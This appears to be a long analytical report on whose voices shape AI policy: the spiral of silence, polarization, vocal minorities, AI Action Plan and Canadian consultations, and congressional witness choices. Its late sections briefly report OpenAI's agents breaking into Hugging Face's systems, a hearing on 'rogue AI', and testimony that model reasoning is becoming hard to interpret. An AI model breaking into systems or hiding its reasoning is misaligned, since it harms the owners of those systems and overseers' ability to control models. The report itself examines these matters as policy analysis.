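### Who stays silent

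In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory she called the spiral of silence, in which people watch which opinions those around them accept. Those who think they are in the minority fear isolation and go quiet. Their silence makes their view look rarer than it is, so more of the people who hold it go quiet too.

People are more likely to express an opinion when they see support for it, but the effect is usually small. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between seeing support for one's opinion and expressing it. That explains about 1% of the variation in who speaks. The correlation rose to 0.34 (about 12% of the variation) when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. The effect was no weaker online than offline.

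A spiral of silence also has to develop over time, so a single survey cannot show it. Matthes therefore surveyed the same people about unemployment three times in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, and found support for the predicted link between changes in the climate of opinion and changes in what people were willing to say.

The small average effect may hide a larger one on some people. *A Spiral of Silence for Some* used three surveys to show that the climate of opinion affected only people with low or moderate certainty in their views, while those who were very certain spoke up regardless. This could matter a great deal for AI risk, because most experts are unsure. If doubt keeps people quiet, the typical expert will go unheard, while someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% or at zero will speak freely. But the surveys covered other political issues, and a researcher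 who is quite certain that nobody knows what AI will do can also be vocal.

When people hold back their views, decision makers hear fewer arguments as well as fewer people. Neuroscience News' *People in the Minority Often Self-Silence, Affecting Their Behavior* describes an experiment in which students talked to a stranger who was working for the researchers. Students with a minority view gave fewer distinct arguments for it than students in the majority gave for theirs. Those who censored themselves still talked, but they pretended to be unsure or indifferent, or changed the subject. Some held back even when the stranger agreed with them.

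People can also become more outspoken when they misjudge what the majority thinks. Ohio State News' *Extremists More Willing To Share Their Opinions, Study Finds* describes research by the psychologists Dale Miller and Kimberly Rios Morrison on attitudes to alcohol at Stanford University, which banned drinking in the common areas of first-year dormitories. In the first study, 37 students rated the ban on a nine-point scale. The average rating was near the midpoint, but most students thought the typical student was more in favour of alcohol than they were.

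In two further studies, the students most in favour of alcohol were the most willing to discuss it with others. Miller and Morrison then showed some students invented figures suggesting that other students disapproved of alcohol. After seeing these figures, the most pro-alcohol students became less willing to talk. Students strongly opposed to alcohol did not become more willing, even when the figures put them in the majority. Morrison suggested that they had too little practice voicing their opinion for one experiment to change the habit.

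The effect therefore amplified only the extreme towards which people believed the group leaned. That would be the most alarmed staff in an AI safety organisation, or the guests most dismissive of AI risk at a conference of enthusiasts. This one-sided amplification also distorts the average of the views expressed.

The Stanford result seems to conflict with the finding that very certain people speak whatever others think, since these students had extreme views and still fell quiet. A likely explanation is that people can hold extreme views without being certain of them. A student can strongly favour parties without having thought much about it. *Minority Opinions*, a review of this research, names people with strong attitudes, and people who depart from the majority in a direction the group admires, as the most likely to voice an unpopular view.

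None of this has been proven to happen in debates about AI. Hendrycks's remark about private worries is consistent with a spiral of silence, but it is an impression, not a measurement. The theory also gives a reason to be cautious in interpreting public concern in 2026, which could have grown faster than private concern. After the heads of the largest laboratories called for a slower pace, worried employees had less to fear from agreeing in public, while sceptics had more to fear from objecting.

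### What discussion does to a group

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), Sunstein, a legal scholar, observed that groups tend to move further in the direction they already leaned after deliberating. One explanation is that most of the arguments made in such a group favor its existing leaning, so members hear new reasons for what they already believed. Another is that people adjust their positions to stay in good standing with the rest of the group.

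*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After the discussions, the Boulder participants were more liberal on all three topics and the Colorado Springs participants were more conservative. The experiment was small and the two cities were chosen for their politics, but it shows how discussion can move two groups further apart even when neither hears from the other.

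In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish three effects of group discussion that are easy to confuse. Discussion homogenizes a group if members' views become more alike, polarizes it if the average view moves towards the nearer end of the scale, and produces domination if the average moves towards the views of particular members. For example, a group's members might average 4 on a five-point scale of concern about AI before discussion. If everyone settles on 4, the group has homogenized. If the average rises to 4.5, it has polarized. If the average falls to 2 because that is the view of the two most senior members, they have dominated the group.

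The groups in the Colorado experiment moved in the direction most of their members already favoured. This can happen without any forceful speaker, so the experiment does not support the common belief that confident speakers sway a meeting by dominating it.

Groups also tend to overlook facts that only one member knows. Since Garold Stasser and William Titus described the problem in 1985, psychologists have studied it with a task called a hidden profile. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the best choice becomes clear only if they pool them all. Members usually keep returning to the facts they share, and the discussion tends to strengthen their initial preferences. The finding draws on at least 65 studies over 25 years. On an AI panel, this tendency would work against a member who alone had seen an unusual test result, whichever side that result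 favoured.

The debate about AI risk includes like-minded groups, such as the safety leaders who met in February 2026. Their high estimates reflect who attended and are not evidence that talking made them more alarmed. Field's experiment with short texts cannot show whether talking has that effect either, because it involved no discussion. Polarization is also not inevitable. Sunstein (2000) notes that it does not systematically occur in the deliberative polls of the political scientist James Fishkin, where participants receive material on each side of an issue.

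### How a few voices come to look like many

People listening to a debate tend to judge how common each view is by how often they hear it. On social media that is a bad guide. Birchtree's *It's just a slice* quotes the psychologist Jay Van Bavel's figure that 10% of users write about 97% of political tweets. On those numbers, the average user in that 10% writes almost 300 times as many political tweets as the average user outside it.

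*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* cites several studies in which the most active users held more extreme opinions than the general population. In a 2024 review excerpted in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content*, Van Bavel, Claire Robertson and Kareena del Rosario compare the resulting picture of public opinion to a funhouse mirror. They argue that people mistake these online norms for everyone's, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) adds that the false impression can influence which policies parties pursue.

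Repetition has a similar effect offline. In the Californian council meetings, 26.5% of the speakers made 62.4% of the appearances. A councillor who remembers speeches instead of counting people will overestimate how many residents share the regulars' views.

However, when most people who hold a popular view keep quiet, a vocal minority may make public perception more accurate. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that Americans underestimated support for popular climate policies by nearly half. The error was slightly smaller in states with many environmental protests (25.9%) than in states with few (28.3%). This comparison fits the idea, but it was exploratory and cannot show that protests caused the difference.

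The closest evidence for AI comes from a survey by Michael and colleagues, who asked 327 NLP researchers in May and June 2022 whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues would agree. Respondents were furthest off on the claim that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field. They guessed on average that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. They also underestimated the share of colleagues who thought the field's effect on the world was good, by more than 15 percentage points. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that pessimists may be overrepresented in public debate.

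Michael and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. People who have no idea tend to guess near 50%, and this alone would produce both errors. It would also explain why respondents correctly saw that the field was divided on whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) should be a priority. Since 58% agreed that it should, anyone guessing "about half" would have been nearly right.

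Other answers are harder to explain this way. About half of the respondents thought that language models would need built-in linguistic structure to solve some important problems, and about half said the same of other expert-designed assumptions. The average guesses of how many held these views were 12 to 19 percentage points too low. These errors moved the guesses away from 50%, in the direction one would expect if enthusiasts for scaling had been more vocal. The respondents who were completely sure of their guesses made the largest errors on average.

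In the survey, 36% of respondents agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed objected only that the comparison was too strong. The survey reached about 5% of its target researchers, and 37% of respondents had heard of it through Twitter, so they may have been unusually exposed to online debate. It also predates ChatGPT, and it asked researchers about one another's views. Officials could misjudge the field by more, because they know fewer researchers personally and rely more on hearings and headlines.

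## Do public consultations on AI favour the loudest respondents?

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include. Most of the 10,068 submissions it published came from individuals, and nearly all of those raised copyright, because AI companies train their models on books, pictures and music, often without paying the people who made them. The plan came out in July and did not mention copyright, so the largest group of respondents had little visible influence on it.

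### Who answered the White House

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, used AI to sort the submissions. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313 of them, about 93%, to individuals and 721 to organisations. Around 95% of the individuals' submissions related to copyright, and over 90% were very short, negative and without substance. About 40% of the individuals gave no name or used an obvious pseudonym.

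On these figures, individuals writing about copyright supplied about 88% of the record. Even if half of Americans considered copyright the most important issue in AI policy, that view would have an amplification ratio of about 1.8.

The number of submissions can differ from the number of people behind them, though. A letter with hundreds of signatures counts as one submission, the same as two angry lines from one person. Paul McCartney was among those who sent or co-signed opinions, according to Tech Brew (2025). The government also removed duplicates before publication, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* from NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation. The published record therefore cannot show how large any form-letter campaigns were. Someone may have organised the wave of copyright comments, or thousands of artists may have had the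 same grievance independently.

### What the plan took up

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the 28-page plan with 755 submissions that it attributed to organisations.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Action on copyright | Nearly all individuals, numerous organisations | Nothing |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing |
| Guardrails for high-risk uses | Many organisations | No guardrails, but some support for testing and research |
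| AI education and retraining | Many organisations, including universities and technology companies | Adopted |
| More data centres and energy | Many organisations | Adopted, with looser environmental rules than they had asked for |
| Cooperation between government and business | Most organisations | Adopted |

Even among organisations, the popularity of a request poorly predicted whether the plan would adopt it. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations and found that the most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. The plan embraced infrastructure but left out the copyright part of data and intellectual property. Only 194 recommendations (4%) dealt with export controls, yet IAPP found that the plan emphasised these more than the comments had.

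Some of the omissions have innocent explanations. The plan proposed no legislation, which would rule out a privacy law whatever people had written. President Trump did discuss copyright in the speech that launched the plan, and argued that enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation. The administration therefore had a position on copyright, though not the one most respondents wanted.

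### Why agreement does not prove influence

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used a computer to compare the topics in the submissions with those in the plan. They concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. Individuals worried more about how AI would affect people's lives, which the plan reflects less. AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* quotes the leaders of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, as calling the plan "written by Big Tech interests". More than 90 organisations launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan".

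Similarities between the comments and the plan cannot prove that charge, because the administration had chosen its direction before anyone commented. An executive order of 23 January 2025 had already called for the plan. The administration then invited comments on actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". A company that wanted fewer rules already agreed with the White House, and any company could tailor its submission to the stated goals. Some of the adopted requests also came from outside industry, such as Carnegie Mellon University's request for more AI education.

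State laws are a harder case. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. IAPP lists this among the ideas that departed from the main themes of the comments. But *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms had asked for federal law to override state rules. Both findings can be right if the request was common among large technology companies and their investors but unusual among organisations in general. In that case, a small group got part of what it wanted on an issue most respondents had not stressed. Its comments may still have made no difference, because these companies also lobby officials directly.

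*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 longer comments from 40 US government consultations related to AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. If officials do favour business on AI, the number of sources businesses cite is unlikely to be the reason. Businesses may still send better evidence of other kinds, such as descriptions from experience of how their own systems work.

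The influence of public comments is easier to judge when a government publishes a draft first. Colombia published a draft AI roadmap in January 2024, took comments for just over a week, and released the final version six days later. The ministry said the comments had improved the roadmap, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes as coming from the public.

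Australia received 510 submissions in 2023 and published a response that linked them to planned government actions, such as setting up a temporary group of experts to design safeguards. The response addressed suggestions from both the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno still do not consider Australia responsive overall. But outsiders can use a published response to check the government's account of what it heard, which they cannot do with a count of matching topics.

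### How machines sorted the comments

Carvão and colleagues gave every comment on the Action Plan to Gemini 1.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google language model. They told it to identify the sender, assign two of six "worldviews", and discard anything "unserious, off-topic, or too vague". The model discarded 485 comments, including one person's request for data centres in Utah and another's claim that AI is a "huckster scam" that "has no place in the future of America".

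The second comment is rude, but it does take a position on AI policy. Carvão and colleagues say they excluded such comments because they offered nothing constructive or actionable, not as a judgment on the views expressed. Yet they kept 463 other comments that also lacked detailed recommendations, many of which attacked AI as theft or hype. Some called for a halt to its development. They could therefore have kept one angry comment and excluded another with much the same message.

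IFP applied a much stricter standard than the Harvard filter, judging more than 8,300 individual submissions to be without substance, about 17 times as many as the filter removed. Judgments about whether untrained respondents have said anything of substance evidently depend a great deal on who makes them.

The 485 discarded comments were under 5% of the total, so losing them barely changed the overall picture. Later steps cost individuals more:

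- IFP singled out the 721 submissions from organisations as the ones most likely to contain substantive ideas.
- Carvão and colleagues chose 45 responses to read closely. Companies, investors and industry associations had written 34 of them, and no individual had written any.
- Tran and colleagues, who studied a wider set of consultations, dropped 10,452 comments for being under two pages long. Individuals had sent about 80% of those. The team also removed mass campaigns.

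Each choice is reasonable for a researcher looking for detailed proposals or citations. Together, they mean that the most careful analyses of AI consultations contain the least information about most respondents.

Categories can also hide opposition. None of the six Harvard worldviews describes people who reject AI. The instructions steered comments about creators' rights towards "Public Interest AI", so an illustrator who wanted AI stopped could share a label with a civil rights group that wanted it made fairer. The labels also depended on the model used, as Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on worldviews only about 85% of the time in the team's comparison.

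Neither IFP nor the Harvard team worked for the White House, so their filters do not explain what the plan left out. But governments have started to use similar tools. According to DSIT's *Consult*, Britain's technology department has been developing a tool of that name, which finds themes in responses and turns them into dashboards for policymakers.

*DOCKET* (2026), which tested how well language models reflect the range of public comments on US rules, gives some reason for concern. About 60% of the models' points were procedural, compared with 16% of people's points. Personal experience made up 5.8% of people's points but only 0.8% of the models'. The models agreed most with government and industry, which tend to write similarly procedural comments. *DOCKET* warns that such models could overlook other respondents when summarising comments, though they would not necessarily do so.

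One way to limit the influence of the loudest respondents is to publish the rules for weighing comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise, and disclose how much weight each kind gets. Form letters would count as a sign of how many people care but not as independent technical evidence, so a mass campaign would still be counted without passing for thousands of separate arguments. This approach will get harder to apply as AI makes it easier to write thousands of comments that all look different.

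### Few submissions on catastrophic risk

People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe were a small part of this consultation. Carvão and colleagues describe those who put long-term and catastrophic risks first as a smaller but tightly knit coalition. They found little such advocacy from industry, with Anthropic as the notable exception. Only about 470 submissions from individuals were about anything other than copyright, so individuals could not have made this group much larger unless they raised catastrophic risk alongside copyright.

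The few responses that did take up the subject differed. *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), from the campaign group ControlAI, compares building human-level AI to building a doomsday machine and warns that "we will all be dead". Davis (2025), writing as an individual, sees a serious risk that people will lose control of AI but finds it hard to judge when the danger will come or what policy is best. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* states that AI threatens humanity's existence, but it also proposes measures that it says would be worthwhile whatever one thinks of that threat, such as building up the government's own expertise.

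IFP counted 605 recommendations, about 13% of the total, on gathering evidence about AI's risks. This category is much broader than extinction risk. It includes routine testing and the reporting of malfunctions, and people who don't fear extinction can support all of it. The White House's plan did back evaluating the reliability of AI systems and researching how they work so that people can control them better. The plan therefore adopted some cautious requests, but this doesn't show that warnings of extinction swayed the White House.

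This record therefore gives little support to critics who say that governments hear too much about extinction. The vocal respondents here were concerned about copyright. Some took the extreme position that AI should be stopped altogether, but mainly because of harms they thought it was already doing.

### Canada's consultation

Canada held a 30-day consultation on its AI strategy in October 2025. More than 11,300 participants, 83% of them individuals, gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions on eight topics. In *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit used a keyword search and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. The search is rough, because someone who writes "ethical" may be either worried or reassured. Still, no single complaint dominated as copyright had in the United States. The range of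 questions may have helped, since it gave people a reason to write about more than their main grievance.

The ministry used four language models to sort the answers, and staff checked the work at several stages. Its summary did not say how many people held each view. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa credits the ministry with disclosing its use of AI and publishing the raw answers, which allowed outsiders to check the result.

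Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, carried out such a check on two topics, education and public trust, each of which had a six-sentence official summary. Mahajan used a language model to score how close in meaning each participant's text was to the nearest summary sentence, and counted participants as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust.

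About 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below that line, so those totals mean little. Who was excluded is more informative. Of the answers Mahajan labels "Distrust in technology and oversight", 88% fell below the line, as did 79% of those criticising the way schools adopt technology. None of the answers about workforce skills or how to build public trust in AI did. Short answers scored lower than long ones, and assertive answers scored somewhat higher than others.

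Mahajan also found that the answers of six randomly chosen participants covered the rest 8% to 9% better than the official summaries did. This comparison is a little unfair to the ministry, since participants' answers may resemble one another in style as well as content. The pattern also has exceptions. Hardly any of the people sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, while half of those who wanted transparency and regulation did. The audit gives good evidence that the summaries missed certain kinds of criticism, but weaker evidence that they filtered out dissent in general.

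The government's summary toned down the views of ordinary respondents. Geist (2026) complains that it also played down the urgency in reports from the government's own expert advisers and presented hard choices as balanced ones.

Canada's AI strategy, released in June 2026, focused on jobs, national control over AI and wider use of the technology, but lacked detail on safety (Ha, 2026, *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*). It did promise to protect workers and children from harm (Baxter, 2026, *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy*). The word "copyright" does not appear in its 50 pages, although the minister had promised to address the subject (Global News, *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*). The US plan also omitted copyright, despite a flood of comments about it that Canada did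 not receive. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but these give no sign that the number of comments helped.

### What a consultation is for

Defenders of open consultation would say that counting comments is the wrong way to judge it. Carole Piovesan, a Canadian lawyer who took part in an earlier national consultation on digital policy, told BetaKit that such exercises offer "a flavour of what the discussion was". She expects them to lean somewhat towards preventing harm, because people want to alert officials to risks while a policy is still taking shape. On this view, a consultation is like a request for bug reports, where the people who respond aren't expected to be typical users.

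Public consultations and surveys serve different purposes, which is a strong answer to the complaint that consultation respondents are unrepresentative. A government that wants to know how many citizens worry about copyright can commission a survey, and will learn more for less money. An open call can reveal a problem that survey designers didn't think to ask about, and it allows contributions from people officials wouldn't have thought to invite.

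The argument that consultations exist to find problems is less convincing as a reason for not responding to them. One clear comment was enough to alert the White House to a problem. The other 8,800 or so comments added little information, but they did not make the problem less serious. A government can have good reasons for rejecting a complaint, and giving those reasons would show that it had considered the argument. US agencies must consider the comments they receive before issuing a binding rule, but the Action Plan was only advisory.

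A government's silence after a consultation may also affect who responds to the next one. Fewer than one in three people across OECD countries think their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. If people with such low expectations write only when they are very angry, governments that ignore consultations will tend to get angrier and less representative responses.

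## Who is invited to testify and to sit on expert panels?

Witnesses can testify before the US Congress only if one of its committees invites them, whereas anyone can answer a public consultation. Hearings therefore largely avoid the self-selection that skews written comments. Any slant comes mostly from the politicians who choose the witnesses, because they have bills they want to pass or block.

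### How committees choose witnesses

Senate committee staff look for suitable witnesses and often interview them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees generally try to represent a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who share one view. Most people accept, because a hearing lets them publicise their opinions, and a committee can subpoena those who refuse.

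The committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, makes the final decision on the witness list. But under a rule described in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025), minority members can demand a day of testimony from witnesses they choose. They rarely do, since the majority usually agrees to invite the people they ask for. Witnesses can also decline the minority's invitation, and the majority doesn't have to subpoena them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that House Democrats sent the company the questions in August 2026 and wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but that only the Republican Speaker could make that happen.

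The way House committees divide witness slots encourages the parties to pick witnesses who oppose each other. *Committee Hearings* (2011), a House Rules Committee guide for members, says that some committees gave the minority a third of the witness slots and others gave it one per panel. A party with one slot has little reason to give it to someone who partly agrees with the other side. A majority that wants support for a bill has no reason to pick such a person either. The guide also advises members to ask one witness about another's written testimony, because this often starts a lively debate.

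A fixed slot can amplify a rare view, as with the four-seat panel described earlier. It can also underrepresent a common one. If 60% of experts hold a view but only one of four witnesses does, that view has an amplification ratio of about 0.4.

The witnesses at a House hearing on 21 May 2025 were Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, the investor Marc Bhargava, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Republicans had just attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large tax bill. Thierer endorsed a moratorium. Kak, the Democrats' witness, argued that the states were the only protection against abuses by large technology companies, according to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation*.

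The two sides disagreed about who should regulate AI, which is a different question from how dangerous it is. In its memo for the hearing, the majority asked about American competitiveness, European law as a "cautionary tale", and China. Witnesses would have had trouble fitting an estimate of the chance of catastrophe into their answers, whether it was 5% or 50%. The majority chooses most of the witnesses and also the subject on which they can disagree.

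### What fits into five minutes

Witnesses usually get about five minutes to speak. This leaves more time for questions, according to a 2015 invitation from the House Oversight Committee, which allows written testimony of any reasonable length. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* notes that House rules guarantee each committee member five minutes to question each witness.

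Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, published the full text of his five-minute statement to the Senate. In about 900 words, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the race to automate AI research, gives three reasons why dangerous behaviour in AI systems will get harder to notice, and makes two policy proposals. One is that companies should cut the share of their computing power used for AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%.

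The statement covered so much that it had almost no room for evidence. Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028, and admitted that the timing was unclear, but did not explain where the number came from or how far other forecasters disagreed. Some of the space went to a comparison with Jurassic Park. The evaluation group METR had been allowed to investigate only one incident at OpenAI, and Kokotajlo likened this to investigating one death at the park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

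Lawmakers' questions can shorten a witness's argument further. At the same hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, replied, "Minus 12 months." He then explained that researchers had studied one OpenAI model the year before and found that its reasoning was not entirely in English and not fully understandable. The short answer is easier to remember than the explanation, and it sounds like a claim about AI in general rather than about one model.

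Five-minute oral testimony does not favour alarm over reassurance. A witness can say "we will lose to China" in that time as easily as "we will lose control". The format is hardest on witnesses who think the answer depends on conditions, because those conditions take time to explain. They can explain them in written testimony, but this only helps people who read it.

### Who has testified since 1960

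The broadest evidence on invitations comes from *How Are Politicians Informed?*, for which Ban, Park and You collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by matching their employers to lists of more than a million organisations. They then used regressions to compare who appeared in the House under different conditions, controlling for differences between committees and issues.

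Federal officials were the largest group, at 25% of witnesses. Businesses and their associations made up 17%, and universities and think tanks 8%. The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, so each witness now accounts for a larger share of the testimony.

The mix of witnesses depends on the hearing's purpose. When a committee is exploring an issue without a bill, it invites relatively more officials, researchers and corporations. Once there is a bill, it invites relatively more trade associations, labour unions and membership groups, and the witnesses become more numerous and varied. Ban and colleagues interpret this as a move from learning about a subject to finding out who will support or oppose a law. If AI hearings work the same way, researchers and companies have an advantage while lawmakers are forming first impressions, and unions come in after a bill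 has been written.

Party politics also affects which experts appear. When the president and the House majority belonged to different parties, the share of federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, while the share of researchers rose by about two. The drop was concentrated on issues the president had prioritized. Committees seem to avoid expertise from the other party's administration.

Committees also need staff to find experts. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology since the 1970s. In the two House committees that had relied on the office most, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks then fell by at least 24% relative to other committees. The closure may not explain all of the drop, because the comparison rests on only two committees and Congress cut committee staff at the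 same time. Still, a committee without scientific staff probably has more trouble finding experts it doesn't already know.

Ban and colleagues also counted words associated with analysis in House testimony. Officials and researchers used the most, while private citizens and religious groups used the fewest. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of these words than private citizens did. Using analytical words does not make a claim correct.

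The study cannot show whether committees favour people with extreme views. Ban and colleagues did not measure witnesses' ideology, because the usual method relies on political donations, and many witnesses and their organisations have never made any. They also could not infer ideology from the type of organisation a witness works for, because organisations of the same type disagree with one another.

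### Six Senate hearings on AI

The closest study on AI is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). It covers six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, under a Democratic majority. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but whether that is right depends on who counts as industry. Leach's list labels eight of the 21 participants (38%) only as industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Three more are labeled as industry and something else, such as academia, which brings the total to 11 (52%). Including two people who had left the industry, both of whom appeared at a hearing for insiders, brings it to 13 (62%). The text of the paper gives the figure as ten of sixteen participants, which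 does not match its list.

The table compares that list with the figures from Ban and colleagues to show more clearly what was unusual about these hearings. The right-hand column sorts Leach's witnesses by their main employer at the time.

| Type of witness | All hearings, 1960–2018 | Six AI hearings, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and trade associations | 17% | 57% (12) |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 33% (7) |
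| Federal officials | 25% | 0 |
| State and local government | 11% | 5% (1) |
| Unions and membership associations | 12% | 0 |
| Everyone else | 27% | 5% (1) |

Businesses had more than three times their usual share of witnesses, and researchers had about four times theirs. Three of the business witnesses came from the media, whose interests often conflict with those of AI companies. The comparison is rough, because 21 people are a small sample and the long-run figures include defence and budget hearings, where officials dominate. But the absence of unions and membership groups fits the pattern Ban and colleagues found for hearings without a bill.

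Leach then grouped participants' statements into themes. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. Leach argues that the industry promoted these ideas, that senators adopted them, and that they made strong regulation seem pointless or unpatriotic.

Leach does not report how often each theme came up, so the method can show that an idea was present but not how common it was. Leach also set out to find industry-dominated framings and takes a critical view of AI from the start, treating it as hype and describing models as copying rather than knowing. A reader with different expectations might have picked out other themes, such as senators' repeated regret about failing to regulate social media.

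One of Leach's examples also doesn't fit the order of the hearings. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have got it from Dally's testimony. Senators may have got the idea from the industry elsewhere, or both men may have used a cliché.

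Leach's evidence does show that being invited to testify does not guarantee influence. Two of the academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the hearing where both testified, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, acknowledged that experts wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

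### Two hearings in late 2026

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The witnesses listed by Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) were:

- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research
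- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, senior vice president of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos
- Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project

Three of the five panelists work on the danger that people will lose control of AI. If that is also their greatest worry, 60% of the panel held that view. At most 8.4% of the researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk, alignment and control, or disempowerment as their greatest worry, so the amplification ratio would be at least 7. That comparison is harsh, though, because the subject was a real break-in by AI agents, which METR had investigated, and it is reasonable for a panel to include many specialists in its subject.

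The witnesses were also more varied than the list suggests. Ohm discussed how existing liability law might apply. Gaudette said AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry", and described an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the main objection to slowing down came from senators. Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did, but Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

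The day before, the chair, Josh Hawley, had announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design, which put him at odds with much of his party. On 1 December, a different chair held a very different hearing. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) was about how AI is "improving American lives". Its witnesses were the founders of two life science companies, the head of a veterans' organisation and the mathematician Terence Tao. None came from an organisation that specialises in AI risk. Someone who saw only one of these hearings would get a badly distorted picture of expert opinion.

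### Extremes, industry or fame?

The case for a bias towards industry is the strongest of the three. Companies and their allies were prominent in Leach's hearings and in May 2025. A House hearing on energy for AI in April 2025 included the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang and an executive from the chipmaker Micron, according to Iyer (2025), in *Transcript*. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* lists two cybersecurity companies, an industry coalition and the AI Now Institute for a hearing on AI and encryption on 10 December 2026. But industry does not have a single position on risk. Cybersecurity companies can gain from fear of AI, while an investor in AI start-ups has more to gain from calm.

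Witness lists also omit much of the industry's access to policymakers. Altman declined to appear at a hearing in September 2026, but OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in the preceding weeks. The president and the Speaker had also met AI executives behind closed doors the day before the hearing. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute partly attributed the friendlier tone of an earlier hearing with Altman to a private dinner he had held for lawmakers. A company with this access can skip a hearing and still reach lawmakers, while a small nonprofit may have no other chance to be heard.

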